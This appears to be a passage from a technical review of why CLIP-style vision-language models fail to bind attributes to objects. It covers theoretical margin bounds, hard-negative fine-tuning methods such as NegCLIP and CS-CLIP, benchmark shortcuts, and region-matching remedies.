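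$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(u_{a_i}+u_{b_i}\right)\;+\;v_{1,a_1}\odot v_{1,b_1}\odot v_{2,a_2}\odot v_{2,b_2}$$

Here *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two properties of object *i*, each *u* and *v* is a learned vector, and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The first part is a bag of concepts. The second part changes when two objects swap properties, but only because each *v* also depends on whether the object comes first or second in the scene. Without that dependence, a swap would leave the product unchanged, just as it does the sum. The first part alone recovered the concepts but not the objects. Across about 500 trained models, the formula best fitted the models that were best at binding new objects.

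This disproves the claim that cosine similarity between single vectors rules out binding, but the experiments made binding easier than it is for CLIP. Training included queries with swapped properties as wrong answers, so the loss rewarded binding, which web captions rarely do. In most of the experiments, the scene encoder received a list of symbols instead of an image, with markers showing where each object began and ended. Each query named at most one object, so no encoder had to fit "a red car and a blue dog" into a single caption vector, as CLIP must. Results were similar for images of coloured squares with coloured borders, even when the squares were noisy and overlapped, but these images are much simpler than photographs, which show thousands of kinds of object.

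### The claimed trade-off

Kang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by a proof. They require an ideal dual encoder to represent basic content, attribute binding, spatial relations and negation. Basic content means, for example, that a picture of a car and a ball scores higher with "car" than with any object it doesn't show. Binding means, among other things, that pictures with swapped attributes have different vectors. They state in the abstract that no embedding space can satisfy any two of the four requirements, but they prove this only for basic content paired with each of the other three.

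The argument for binding has two steps. The first looks for the best vector for a picture of two objects, defined as the one most similar to the vectors of those two objects and least similar to all others. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, the best choice is the sum of the two, rescaled to length one. The second step adds the attributes. Kang and colleagues assume that an attribute moves the vector of any object in the same direction and by the same amount:

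$$i(\text{red car}) = (1-\delta)\,i(\text{car}) + p\,t(\text{red})$$

If a picture's vector is the sum of the vectors for its objects and attributes, a red car with a black ball has the same vector as a black car with a red ball. Both are the sum of "car", "ball", "red" and "black", so the vector can't distinguish the two pictures.

Each step assumes more than the requirements imply. The content requirement is only a ranking, which many vectors besides the sum can satisfy. In the small example, (4, 2, 0, −2) ranks both "car" and "dog" above "cat" and differs from the vector of the swapped scene. The second step is decisive, because if "red" adds the same vector to every object, the encoder is a bag of concepts by assumption, and the loss of binding follows without any geometric argument. Lo makes essentially this objection.

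Kang and colleagues checked their result by adding random noise to the attribute's contribution, and the two swapped pictures still had a cosine of about 1. But a product term differs from random noise because it depends on which attribute is paired with which object. They also require only that the cosine be less than 1, so a value slightly below 1 is enough.

The sum describes part of what CLIP does fairly well. The more objects a COCO photograph contained, the further its vector was from the vector for any one object's label. With more than six to eight objects, the labels matched the photographs about as well as they matched images of random noise.

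They conclude from the proof that neither retraining CLIP nor transforming its vectors can help, so a fix has to abandon single vectors. As evidence, they trained CLIP further on their own artificial scenes, and its accuracy on a four-way spatial test fell from 30.5% to 25.5%, where chance is 25%. For attributes, LABCLIP contradicts this conclusion. It transforms only the caption vectors and still compares one vector with one vector, yet it gets most colour swaps in artificial scenes right. The conclusion has more support for left and right, because several other attempts to train CLIP-style models on spatial relations also ended near chance.

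### How much room a vector has

Lo restates the requirements as two inequalities. A picture's score with its own caption must exceed its score with the caption of any other scene by some fixed margin, and its score with each object it contains must exceed its score with any object it doesn't. Vectors of *N* numbers can satisfy both for scenes of up to *N*/2 objects, which is 256 objects for CLIP's 512 numbers.

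The limit of *N*/2 comes from the second inequality, and an example with vectors of two numbers shows why. If "car", "dog", "cat" and "horse" lie in that order around a circle, the straight line from "car" to "cat" crosses the line from "dog" to "horse". The score of the crossing point is a weighted average of the scores of "car" and "cat", and also of the scores of "dog" and "horse". So for a picture of a car and a cat, "car" and "cat" can't both score above both "dog" and "horse", and vectors of two numbers can handle only one object at a time.

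Below the limit, the proof puts each picture at the same point as its own caption, so their cosine is 1 and every other caption scores lower. This shows that the geometry allows binding, but the construction is a lookup table, so it gives no rule for new scenes. It also doesn't show what training would find.

The product construction supplies a rule, and the vector length it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts. The proof's guarantee is loose, however. For two-object scenes drawn from 30 objects and 30 attributes, its formula gives a length of about 13,500 numbers for 95% certainty, far more than CLIP's vectors have, but the simulations worked with much shorter vectors.

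### Paraphrases and swaps

In a search engine, "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue dog and a red car" should have similar vectors because they mean the same thing. "A blue car and a red dog" should have a different vector because the colors are swapped. All three captions contain the same words, so an encoder can't meet both requirements using only which words appear.

Lo measures this conflict with a neutral caption, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue", which lists the words without pairing them. Suppose the true caption and its swap each have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with the neutral caption. Each then lies within a distance of √(2δ) of it, so the two lie within 2√(2δ) of each other. A picture vector of length one can't score two captions further apart than the distance between them, which gives

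$$\text{margin} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2\delta}.$$

This holds for any image encoder, whatever its vector length or training. Lo then measured how close 18 published text encoders come to this ceiling, using captions made from ten objects and six colours. The table shows four of the encoders.

| Text encoder | δ | Ceiling | Distance between caption and swap | Share used (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.112 | 0.936 | 0.237 | 25 |
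| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.162 | 1.131 | 0.293 | 26 |
| SigLIP 2, base size | 0.112 | 0.940 | 0.299 | 32 |
| NegCLIP | 0.107 | 0.916 | 0.320 | 35 |

All 18 models used between 25% and 35% of the possible separation between swapped captions. They could therefore move these captions about three times as far apart without moving either one further from the neutral caption, so the need to keep paraphrases together can't explain today's failures.

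The existing distance between the true and swapped captions would be enough to tell them apart if the picture's vector pointed even slightly in the direction from the swapped caption to the true one. Suppose the picture's vector, which has length 1, had a component of 0.1 in that direction. With ViT-B/32, the true caption would then score about 0.024 higher, which at CLIP's temperature would favour it by about 11 to 1. CLIP's near-chance results on swaps suggest that its picture vectors have almost no component in that direction, which fits the finding that the two encoders represent binding in different directions.

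The measurement has narrow limits. It covers only colours, uses one wording for the neutral caption, and looks at the text side alone.

### Nested descriptions

Many captions contain phrases inside phrases, as in "a woman holding a dog that wears a blue collar". Lo studies what happens to binding in such structures, using an idealised encoder that builds a caption's vector as a tree. Each branch point has *b* parts. The encoder multiplies the vector of each part by a role vector of plus and minus ones, which marks its place, then adds the results and rescales the total to length one. It repeats this through *D* levels until one vector remains. If two words at the bottom of the tree change places, the margin at the top is

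$$m(D) = 2\,b^{-D}.$$

The margin shrinks with depth because each level dilutes the effect of a swap. Swapping two parts at the lowest branch point changes two of its *b* terms, which gives a margin of 2/*b*. At each level above, that branch is only one of *b* terms, so the margin shrinks by another factor of *b*. With two parts at each branch point, the margin is 1 at depth one, 0.5 at depth two, 0.25 at depth three and 0.125 at depth four.

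How many levels of nesting a vector can represent depends on the smallest margin a model can detect. Unrelated random vectors of 512 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.044 by chance. Lo sets the threshold at ten times that, 0.44, so binding survives to depth two with two parts per branch point and only to depth one with three. If the threshold were 0.044, binding would survive to depth five with two parts and depth three with three. Under either threshold, one more level of two-way branching needs vectors four times as long.

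The formula is exact only if unrelated vectors have zero similarity. For vectors of finite length, Lo's proof that the margin stays close to the formula has one gap. The proof needs the numbers inside each intermediate vector to stay roughly equal in size, which Lo proves on average but not with high probability. In simulations with vectors of 65,536 numbers, the margin multiplied by *b* to the power *D* stayed within 0.014 of the predicted value of 2.

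In the simulations, swapping certain words far apart in the tree also left the encoded vector unchanged, however long the vectors were. This happens when the encoder uses the same role vectors at every level, because multiplying by the same one twice cancels out. Using new role vectors at each level removes the problem.

The limit applies to encoders that build vectors in this way, and CLIP doesn't seem to be one of them, since product formulas don't fit its vectors. A different encoder could memorise any finite list of nested captions. Lo lists as future work measuring the margin at different depths for real nested captions in real text encoders, which would connect the theory to practice.

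### From ideal vectors to real encoders

Only the simplest part of the theory has been tested on real captions, the rule that the distance between two captions limits the gap between their scores. For each of 14 models, Lo sorted SugarCrepe's swap and replacement items by this distance. Accuracy rose steadily from 58% in the tenth with the smallest distances to 93% in the tenth with the largest. Items with below-median distances accounted for 73% of all errors.

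This result fits the rule, but it only weakly supports the rest of the theory. A false caption with a replaced noun is further from the true caption than one with swapped words, but it is also easier to reject simply because the picture doesn't show the object. Differences between models are harder to explain by distance. A model's average distance between captions on SugarCrepe had almost no correlation with its accuracy (0.07), so spreading captions further apart doesn't by itself make a model better at choosing between them.

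The same holds for pictures. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) compared 26 image encoders on a task that requires matching a picture to another with the same shapes in the same positions but in different colours. It also measured how evenly each encoder's vectors spread through the space, which many training methods try to maximise. None of its three measures of spread predicted success on the task, with correlations between 0.02 and 0.11. The eight CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models, all trained on pictures with captions, scored between 9% and 14%, while Barlow Twins, trained on pictures alone, reached 45%.

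All of these encoders have vectors long enough to bind a few shapes, so the large differences between them must come mostly from their training objectives and architectures. The two best encoders use an older type of network than most of the others, which makes it hard to separate these causes. The task compares pictures only with other pictures. To match pictures with captions, an encoder that does well on it would still need a text encoder that represents the same bindings in the same directions.

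## Does training on wrong captions fix the score?

Random batches almost never contain a rearranged copy of the true caption, so researchers write such copies, called hard negatives, and add them to the batch. Most fine-tune the pretrained CLIP on COCO because training from scratch takes a lot of compute.

### NegCLIP

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by training CLIP ViT-B/32 further on batches with added wrong captions and similar pictures. For every caption, a program makes a wrong one by swapping two parts of the same kind, such as two nouns, two adjectives or two verb phrases. For example, "a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water" becomes "a zebra eating grass and a horse drinking water". Before training, they used CLIP to find each picture's three nearest neighbours in the dataset. During training, they drew one of the three and added it to the batch with its own true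 and swapped captions. A batch of *N* pairs thus grows to 2*N* pictures and 4*N* captions.

With *ỹⱼ* for the vector of the swapped copy of caption *j*, the part of the loss that looks for picture *i*'s caption becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+\sum_{j} e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot \tilde y_j}}$$

where both sums run over the enlarged batch. The second sum is the only change to CLIP's loss. The other part, which looks for a caption's picture, leaves the swapped captions out because no picture belongs to them.

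On ARO, accuracy rose from 63% to 81% for relations, from 62% to 71% for attributes, and from 46% to 86% for word order on COCO captions. But the figure for relations is an average that gives each relation equal weight. Accuracy rose much more for some relations than for others, and it fell for some.

| ARO accuracy (%) | CLIP | Trained further on COCO, no swaps | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47 | 88 | 99 |
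| on | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| under | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| in front of | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| to the left of | 49 | 50 | 50 |

"In front of" and "behind" describe the same arrangement from opposite ends. A model that ignored the relation and only preferred captions naming the nearer object first would gain on one exactly what it lost on the other, so the two accuracies would add up to about 100%. NegCLIP's add up to 104%, though this is only a rough check because the two rows use different pictures. Most of the shift also appears after training without swapped captions, so it probably comes from COCO, where people tend to mention the foreground first. When every spatial case counts equally, accuracy rises from about 50% to 55%.

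### Pictures for the wrong captions

Swapping words by rule often produces nonsense, such as "a person riding on four slope". *TripletCLIP* (Patel, Kusumba and colleagues, 2024) used a language model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite each caption so that it could no longer describe the same picture. An image generator, SDXL-Turbo, then made a picture for each rewritten caption, which gave about 13 million extra pairs. TripletCLIP applies NegCLIP's loss twice, once to train the model to match the original picture to the original caption over the rewritten one, and once to match the generated picture to the rewritten caption over the original. A rewritten caption such as "a blue horse" is therefore wrong for one picture and right for another, so the model can't lower its loss just by giving that caption a low score everywhere.

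Patel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on CC12M for the same number of steps. The baseline, trained without wrong captions, scored 63.5% on SugarCrepe. Adding NegCLIP's kind of wrong captions raised the score to 68.0%, and using wrong captions written by Mistral instead raised it to 72.9%. TripletCLIP, which adds generated pictures to Mistral's captions, scored 74.5%, so most of its gain over NegCLIP came from better-written captions. On SugarCrepe's swaps, TripletCLIP did slightly worse than NegCLIP for objects and slightly better for attributes. The pictures helped more with ordinary recognition, raising ImageNet accuracy from 19.1% to 23.3%.

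On a two-way test built from the same kind of data, TripletCLIP's group score was 64.3%, against 24.6% for ordinary CLIP training. Patel and colleagues attribute part of this gap to spurious correlations. A likely candidate is the clue the BiVLC classifiers used, since each item pairs an original picture with a generated one.

### Softening the loss

CLIP gives a caption and its altered copy almost the same vector, so a loss that forces the two apart can disturb other things the model has learned. *Preserving Multi-Modal Capabilities of Pre-trained VLMs for Improving Vision-Linguistic Compositionality* (Oh, Cho and colleagues, 2024) introduces FSC-CLIP, which limits this damage by applying part of the loss to a finer comparison. For each word piece, FSC-CLIP averages the picture's patch vectors, giving more weight to patches that resemble the piece, and compares the piece with that average.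 The sum of these comparisons is a second score, also trained to separate the true caption from its altered copies.

FSC-CLIP also reduces the loss on examples the model already gets right. Each picture comes with its true caption and three altered ones. If the model gives the true caption a probability *p* among the four, the method multiplies the loss by (1 − *p*)², which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.9. The method also sets the training target for the true caption to 98.5% instead of 100%, and gives each altered caption 0.5%, because an altered caption may still be partly correct.

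FSC-CLIP averaged 54.2% over 11 composition benchmarks, compared with 52.4% for NegCLIP and 46.1% for CLIP. On 21 tests of classification by class name, FSC-CLIP scored 55.7%, NegCLIP 55.9% and CLIP 57.1%. In this comparison, the softer loss function improved composition more than NegCLIP did, with about the same drop in classification. CE-CLIP, another method that trains on wrong captions, fell to 49.9% on classification.

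### Single phrases and relations

NegCLIP alters whole captions, so its loss doesn't directly test whether each detail in a caption is true. CS-CLIP, by Kargi and colleagues, adds training on the parts. A language model splits each COCO caption into noun phrases, such as "a brown horse", and relations, such as "horse near barn". It then makes a minimally edited false version of each part, called a foil, such as "horse inside barn". The method keeps NegCLIP's loss for whole captions and adds, at half weight, a loss for the parts:

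$$-\log\frac{e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot u_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot u_j}+e^{\,t\,x_i\cdot \tilde u_i}}$$

Here *uᵢ* is the vector of a part of caption *i*, *ũᵢ* is the vector of its foil, and the *uⱼ* are the vectors of parts from all the captions in the batch. The loss trains the model to score picture *i* higher with its own phrase than with the foil or with phrases from other pictures. A corresponding term trains it to pick the picture that fits each phrase. At test time CS-CLIP computes one cosine per caption, as CLIP does.

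The next table gives accuracy on the half-truth test. For the last column, a true addition must also raise the score.

| Accuracy (%) | COCO, details by Qwen | COCO, details by Mistral | CC3M, details by Qwen | True and false additions both right (COCO, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 34.0 | 28.6 | 36.1 | 18.9 |
| NegCLIP | 53.8 | 45.2 | 55.3 | 32.2 |
| FSC-CLIP, trained on CC3M | 61.3 | 54.0 | 67.5 | 24.2 |
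| CS-CLIP | 76.4 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 58.2 |

CS-CLIP scored 76.4% under the conditions closest to its training, with COCO pictures and details written by Qwen. Its score drops by about ten points when Mistral writes the details or the pictures come from the web. On the web pictures, the version of FSC-CLIP trained on that collection scores slightly higher than CS-CLIP, but FSC-CLIP's results seem to come largely from a preference for short text. On relations, FSC-CLIP rejected the false addition in 51.8% of cases but got both the true and the false addition right in only 12.2%. So in most cases where it rejected the false addition, a true addition didn't raise the score either. The corresponding figures for CS-CLIP are 79.2% and 60.0%.

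Most of the improvement comes from the foils. Training on phrases without foils gave 46.0%, little more than the 43.8% from ordinary further training on COCO. Foils that edited whole captions instead of phrases did almost as well as CS-CLIP, scoring 66.5% to CS-CLIP's 73.6% on added objects and attributes, and 82.7% to its 79.2% on added relations. Both encoders also had to change, since training only one left accuracy on relations near 50%. This fits the earlier finding that CLIP's two encoders record binding in different directions.

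The foils raise accuracy even though roughly a quarter of them may be accidentally true. Training on Mistral's foils gave lower accuracy than training on Qwen's, even on test details that Mistral wrote, so CS-CLIP hasn't merely learned to spot Qwen's style.

The gains are much smaller when a model must pick the right picture as well as the right caption. On seven benchmarks with two or more pictures per item, CS-CLIP's group accuracy averaged 27.8%. Ordinary further training on COCO gave 27.2%, and adding NegCLIP's swapped captions lowered it to 25.7%. On Winoground, CS-CLIP and NegCLIP both had a group score of 8.0%, compared with 7.8% for CLIP and 16.7% for random scoring.

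### Correct captions that the training teaches models to reject

A model trained with altered captions only as wrong answers can reduce its loss by giving a low score to any caption that looks altered. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this with hard positives, which are small changes to a caption that leave it true. For "cutting board next to pan", the false version replaces "next to" with "far from", and the hard positive replaces it with "near". They also tested swaps. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the false version is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat".

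There are 27,443 items with replaced words and 28,748 with swaps. As on SugarCrepe++, a model must score both true captions above the false one. The table compares this with the usual test, which uses only the original caption and the false one.

| Accuracy (%) | Replaced word, usual test | Replaced word, with hard positive | Swap, usual test | Swap, with hard positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 |
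| People | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.1 |
| Wrong captions only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 74.3 | 60.5 |
| Wrong captions and hard positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 73.2 | 61.1 |

DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP trained on descriptions written by a language model and on captions with one wrong phrase (hard negatives). It beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual test with replaced words, but by only 2 points when the test also includes a correct rewording. NegCLIP's lead over CLIP shrinks less, from 7 points to 5. All scores should drop somewhat on a stricter test, and CLIP's 15-point drop is close to the drop in chance level. So hard negatives don't always do as much harm as they did in DAC-LLM, the worst case here, which trained heavily on replaced words.

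The average scores support the explanation. On the items with replaced words, CLIP gave the original captions 0.234, the false ones 0.226 and the correct rewordings (hard positives) 0.229, so its scores hardly changed with the wording. DAC-LLM gave them 0.160, 0.134 and 0.131. For a photograph of brown grass, DAC-LLM scored the correct rewording "chestnut grass" at 0.134, below both "brown grass" at 0.152 and the false "blue grass" at 0.143. It also scored the original captions lower than CLIP did, so a data filter that used DAC-LLM with a cut-off chosen for CLIP would discard many more correct pairs.

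Kamath and colleagues tried to correct this by having Llama 2, a language model, write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions. The last row of the table shows the result of training on these together with wrong captions. The average score for hard positives returned almost to that of the original captions (0.231 against 0.232), while false captions scored 0.220. This is a real improvement, but on the strict test it adds only about 2 points for replaced words and less than 1 for swaps, and people still score some 40 points higher.

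The fix also seems to work only for the kinds of rewording in the training data. Training on hard positives made by swapping did not help with synonyms, or vice versa. Training on hard positives without wrong captions taught the model the opposite error of treating every change as unimportant.

SugarCrepe++ makes a similar check with freer rewordings, because the original SugarCrepe tests only captions whose wording overlaps heavily, according to *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024). *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts* (2024) describes the false caption in SugarCrepe++ as closer in wording to one true caption than the two true captions are to each other. A model that relies on shared words will therefore tend to pair the false caption with a true one.

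Kargi and colleagues scored many fine-tuned models on both versions and on seven classification tests. The CLIC method in the table comes from *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*.

| Accuracy (%) | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.8 | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| NegCLIP | 82.5 | 62.7 | 58.2 |
| CE-CLIP | 85.9 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| FSC-CLIP, trained on COCO | 85.2 | 67.5 | 61.2 |
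| CS-CLIP | 82.2 | 67.4 | 59.9 |
| CLIC | 81.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

CE-CLIP gains 9 points on SugarCrepe but loses 4 on SugarCrepe++. Much of its apparent progress must therefore be a response to wording. CLIC has the smallest gain on SugarCrepe and the largest on SugarCrepe++. FSC-CLIP and CS-CLIP improve by about 8 points on SugarCrepe++, which simply scoring altered captions lower can't explain.

Similar gains are possible without wrong captions. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (Li, Huang and Tian, 2026) avoids them because they are costly and noisy and can make a model oversensitive. Its method hides the attribute and relation words in a caption and trains the model to fill them in from the picture. It also hides the matching regions of the picture and trains the model to rebuild them from the caption. After training on COCO,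 the model scored 73.1% on relations and 68.5% on attributes in ARO, compared with 64.3% and 66.2% after ordinary training on the same data. On What's Up, a test of spatial relations, it scored 43.2%, where chance is 41.7%.

### Familiar pairs and new ones

A model that has learned to bind attributes to objects should recognise a purple lemon even if it never saw the words "purple lemon" in training. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (ICML 2026) tested this on artificial scenes, where the researchers knew exactly which pairs of attribute and object the training had covered. For all nine CLIP backbones, accuracy was highest on scenes with only familiar pairs, lower when some pairs were new, and lowest when all were new.

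The same paper shows how this weakness can stay hidden on real benchmarks. Most of these methods train on COCO. In ARO's attribute test, the true captions contain pairs that occur in COCO 79.8% of the time, and the false captions only 41.8%. Suppose that these are shares of captions, and that a scorer ignores the picture, picks whichever caption contains a COCO pair, and tosses a coin when both or neither do. It would be right in

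$$50\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(79.8\% - 41.8\%) = 69\%$$

of cases. NegCLIP scores 71%. This doesn't prove that NegCLIP works this way, but its score on this test is hardly evidence of binding.

Only 1.2% of the items contain no COCO pair, so ARO almost never tests new pairs. On just the items where all or none of the pairs occur in COCO, the advantage disappeared and the ranking of the methods changed. Accuracy was also lower on new pairs than on familiar ones in BiVLC and in VisMin, a test with minimally different pictures, though the results there were noisier.

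### Classification and negation

Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that NegCLIP's training caused no substantial loss on ordinary tasks, but a later comparison by Kargi and colleagues found one. Average accuracy on their seven classification tests fell from 63.6% for CLIP to 58.2% for NegCLIP. Ordinary further training on COCO gave 62.0%, so the altered captions account for most of the loss. Accuracy fell more on sketches than on photographs. On a sketch version of ImageNet, CLIP scored 46.4%, CS-CLIP 38.0% and NegCLIP 35.9%.

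How much classification accuracy a model loses depends on how strongly it is trained. When Kargi and colleagues raised CS-CLIP's learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00002, its half-truth accuracy rose from 66.6% to 78.8%, but its classification accuracy fell from 61.7% to 56.5%. Most of these methods improved retrieval on COCO and Flickr8k, but they were trained on similar data.

Training on negation can do more damage than these averages show. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) examined ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on 228,000 examples with negation. For some queries containing "no" or "not", ConCLIP returned pictures unrelated to the rest of the query. Earlier work had found that it gives all negated captions nearly the same vector, whatever they negate.

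One evaluation used 900 short queries to search 25,000 COCO pictures, such as a query for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. A multimodal language model then judged whether the top result fitted the query and lacked the excluded thing. CLIP succeeded on 44.9% of queries, ConCLIP on 30.7%, and NegCLIP, whose wrong captions are made only by rearranging words, on 46.0%. A CLIP trained on 12 million negation examples succeeded on 53.1%, so this kind of training can work if it avoids the collapse.

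The usual measurements don't reveal ConCLIP's problem. Its average classification accuracy is 63.7%, the same as CLIP's, and it does slightly better than CLIP on NegBench's own retrieval measure.

Sammani and colleagues got 54.3% without any fine-tuning. They trained a linear classifier on the text encoder's internal vectors for 4,000 captions and their negated versions. By the fourth layer, it distinguished the two at least 99% of the time. Shifting a query's internal vectors in the direction the classifier found improved the search. CLIP's text encoder therefore represents the word "not", although the word has little effect on the final score.

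### Numbers, times and brands

These methods mostly train on wrong objects, attributes and relations. NegCLIP adds no new words to a caption, so its wrong captions never contain a new number. TripletCLIP's instruction to Mistral does list counting among the things to change. CS-CLIP's instruction allows changing the quantity in a noun phrase, but its preferred setting samples only relations, so it probably trains on few wrong numbers.

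Counting still improves a little. On the counting tests that Kargi and colleagues collected, CLIP averaged 34.3%, CS-CLIP 37.7% and NegCLIP 38.4%. NegCLIP gains as much as CS-CLIP without training on wrong numbers, so the improvement probably comes from COCO, whose captions state counts far more often than web captions do. The specialised training on checked counting captions had a much larger effect on CountBench.

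None of these recipes lists clock times or brands among the details to change. COCO would provide few examples anyway, because editing a true caption can only falsify details it mentions, and people describing everyday photographs seldom write down the time on a clock or the brand of a laptop. Training on these errors would require pictures whose captions state the time or brand correctly, along with correct rewordings, such as "3:15" for "a quarter past three". Without the rewordings, the model could learn to lower its score for an unfamiliar way of giving the time, as DAC-LLM did for "chestnut grass".

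## Does matching phrases to regions fix the score?

Training on wrong captions doesn't change CLIP's last step, which takes the cosine between one vector for the picture and one for the caption. Several groups have changed that step so that the phrase "red car" is compared mainly with the part of the picture where the car is. This fixes many errors on captions with swapped colours, but it helps much less with size, number and relations.

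### A test made only of swaps

Miranda and colleagues built a benchmark called BISCOR-CTRL to test almost only binding. They rendered scenes of simple solids by computer, wrote a caption for each, such as "A large cube and a small cylinder", and swapped two details in the caption, in this case the sizes. Then they rendered the scene again to match the swapped caption. Each item therefore has two pictures with the same layout and two captions with the same words. The benchmark covers colour, size, material and quantity, with 1,000 test items for each. Both pictures come from the same renderer, so a model can't use the difference between photographs and generated pictures, as it can on BiVLC.

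With the ordinary cosine, the five encoders tested had average group scores between 1.4% and 8.5%, where random scoring gives 16.7%. To see how a model can do worse than random, write $s_{ab}$ for the score of caption *a* with picture *b*, as for Winoground, and combine an item's four scores in three ways:

$$B=\tfrac12(s_{00}+s_{11}-s_{01}-s_{10}),\quad C=\tfrac12(s_{00}+s_{01}-s_{10}-s_{11}),\quad P=\tfrac12(s_{00}+s_{10}-s_{01}-s_{11})$$

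*B* measures how much the right pairings outscore the wrong ones. *C* is the model's preference for one caption regardless of the picture, and *P* is its preference for one picture regardless of the caption. The model picks the right caption for both pictures exactly when *B* is larger than the size of *C*. It picks the right picture for both captions exactly when *B* is larger than the size of *P*. The group score requires the model to do both.

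If the four scores are random, *P*, *C* and *B* tend to be about the same size. In a real encoder, *B* is tiny because the two captions have nearly the same vector, while *P* and *C* can be larger. A group score near zero therefore doesn't mean the model scores swapped captions higher.

### Crop, split, match, average

Miranda and colleagues' remedy, structure-guided inference, needs no training and has four steps:

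1. Cut the picture into crops of several sizes and shapes, including the whole picture. With overlapping crops this gives 270 per picture.
2. Split the caption into phrases such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
3. Compute CLIP's vector for every crop and every phrase, and find the crop with the highest cosine for each phrase.
4. Average these highest cosines.

The score for picture *I* and caption *T*, with crop vectors *vᵢ* and *M* phrase vectors *lⱼ*, is

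$$\text{score}(I,T)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\,\cos(v_i,l_j).$$

| BISCOR-CTRL group score (%) | Average, ordinary cosine | Average, with matching | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Perception Encoder, base | 8.5 | 44.7 | 91.3 | 55.5 | 16.9 | 15.3 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 4.5 | 47.6 | 94.9 | 68.3 | 7.1 | 20.2 |
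| SigLIP 2, largest | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

The four right-hand columns give the scores with matching. The largest SigLIP 2 averages 56.4%, with nearly perfect scores in two categories and close to chance in two others.

The method probably fails on size because it enlarges every crop to the encoder's input size, so a small cube in a tight crop looks much like a large one. "Large" is also relative to the other object, which a tight crop leaves out. For quantity, the best crop has to contain every object the phrase counts, and CLIP counts badly even then.

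The researchers took the phrases from the scene descriptions, which guaranteed a perfect split. When they used a standard parsing program instead, the results barely changed, at 25.5% for CLIP and 45.7% for the base SigLIP 2.

Miranda and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that the frozen encoders already hold compositional information that the global cosine underuses. For colour, there is a simpler explanation, because even a strict bag-of-words scorer would pass this test if it could use crops. In the photograph of the red car and the blue dog, if each word adds 0.15 to the score on a crop that shows only what it describes, and half that on the whole picture, then "red car" and "blue dog" each score 0.30 on their own crops. "Blue car" and "red dog" score at most 0.15 on any crop. The full caption scores 0.30 with the colours in either order. Averaging the two phrase scores with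 the full-caption score gives 0.30 for the true caption and 0.20 for the swapped one.

The crop contains only one object, so the encoder doesn't have to work out which colour belongs to which object. It only has to recognise a single coloured object, which earlier tests had found CLIP can do. The gains show that the usual scoring method limits performance, but they provide little evidence about what the whole picture's vector contains.

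### Learning the matches

The same researchers also trained a network to find the matches itself. It takes CLIP's patch vectors and word-piece vectors, which ordinary scoring discards, processes them together in four transformer layers, and outputs one score. They kept CLIP's two encoders frozen and trained only the new network's 13.3 million weights, about 9% as many as CLIP has. As a control, they trained the same network on only the two pooled vectors. They also retrained all of CLIP's weights on the same data.

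The training data was either COCO or TROHN-Img, a set derived from COCO that adds generated wrong captions and a generated picture for each.

| Group score (%) | BiVLC, swaps | BISCOR-CTRL, average | BISCOR-CTRL, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 13.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| CLIP, all weights retrained, TROHN-Img | 27.9 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| CLIP + network on pooled vectors, TROHN-Img | 15.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
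| CLIP + network on patches and words, TROHN-Img | 39.0 | 13.2 | 46.4 |
| CLIP + network on patches and words, COCO | 24.0 | 15.1 | 49.5 |
| Perception Encoder, all weights retrained, TROHN-Img | 43.7 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Perception Encoder + network on patches and words, COCO | 33.7 | 30.0 | 72.4 |

Retraining helps on BiVLC, whose pictures resemble the training data, but the gain hardly transfers to the rendered scenes, where NegCLIP, TripletCLIP and FSC-CLIP also stay below 2%. The network that takes patches and words as input does transfer, and it transfers better after training on plain COCO than on data with generated wrong captions. Miranda and colleagues suggest that the noisier data encourages shortcuts.

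The improvement transfers mostly for colour. CLIP with the network trained on COCO scores 1.6% on size, 0.1% on material and 9.2% on quantity, so its average of 15.1% is still slightly below chance. With Perception Encoder, scores in these three categories are between 12% and 20%.

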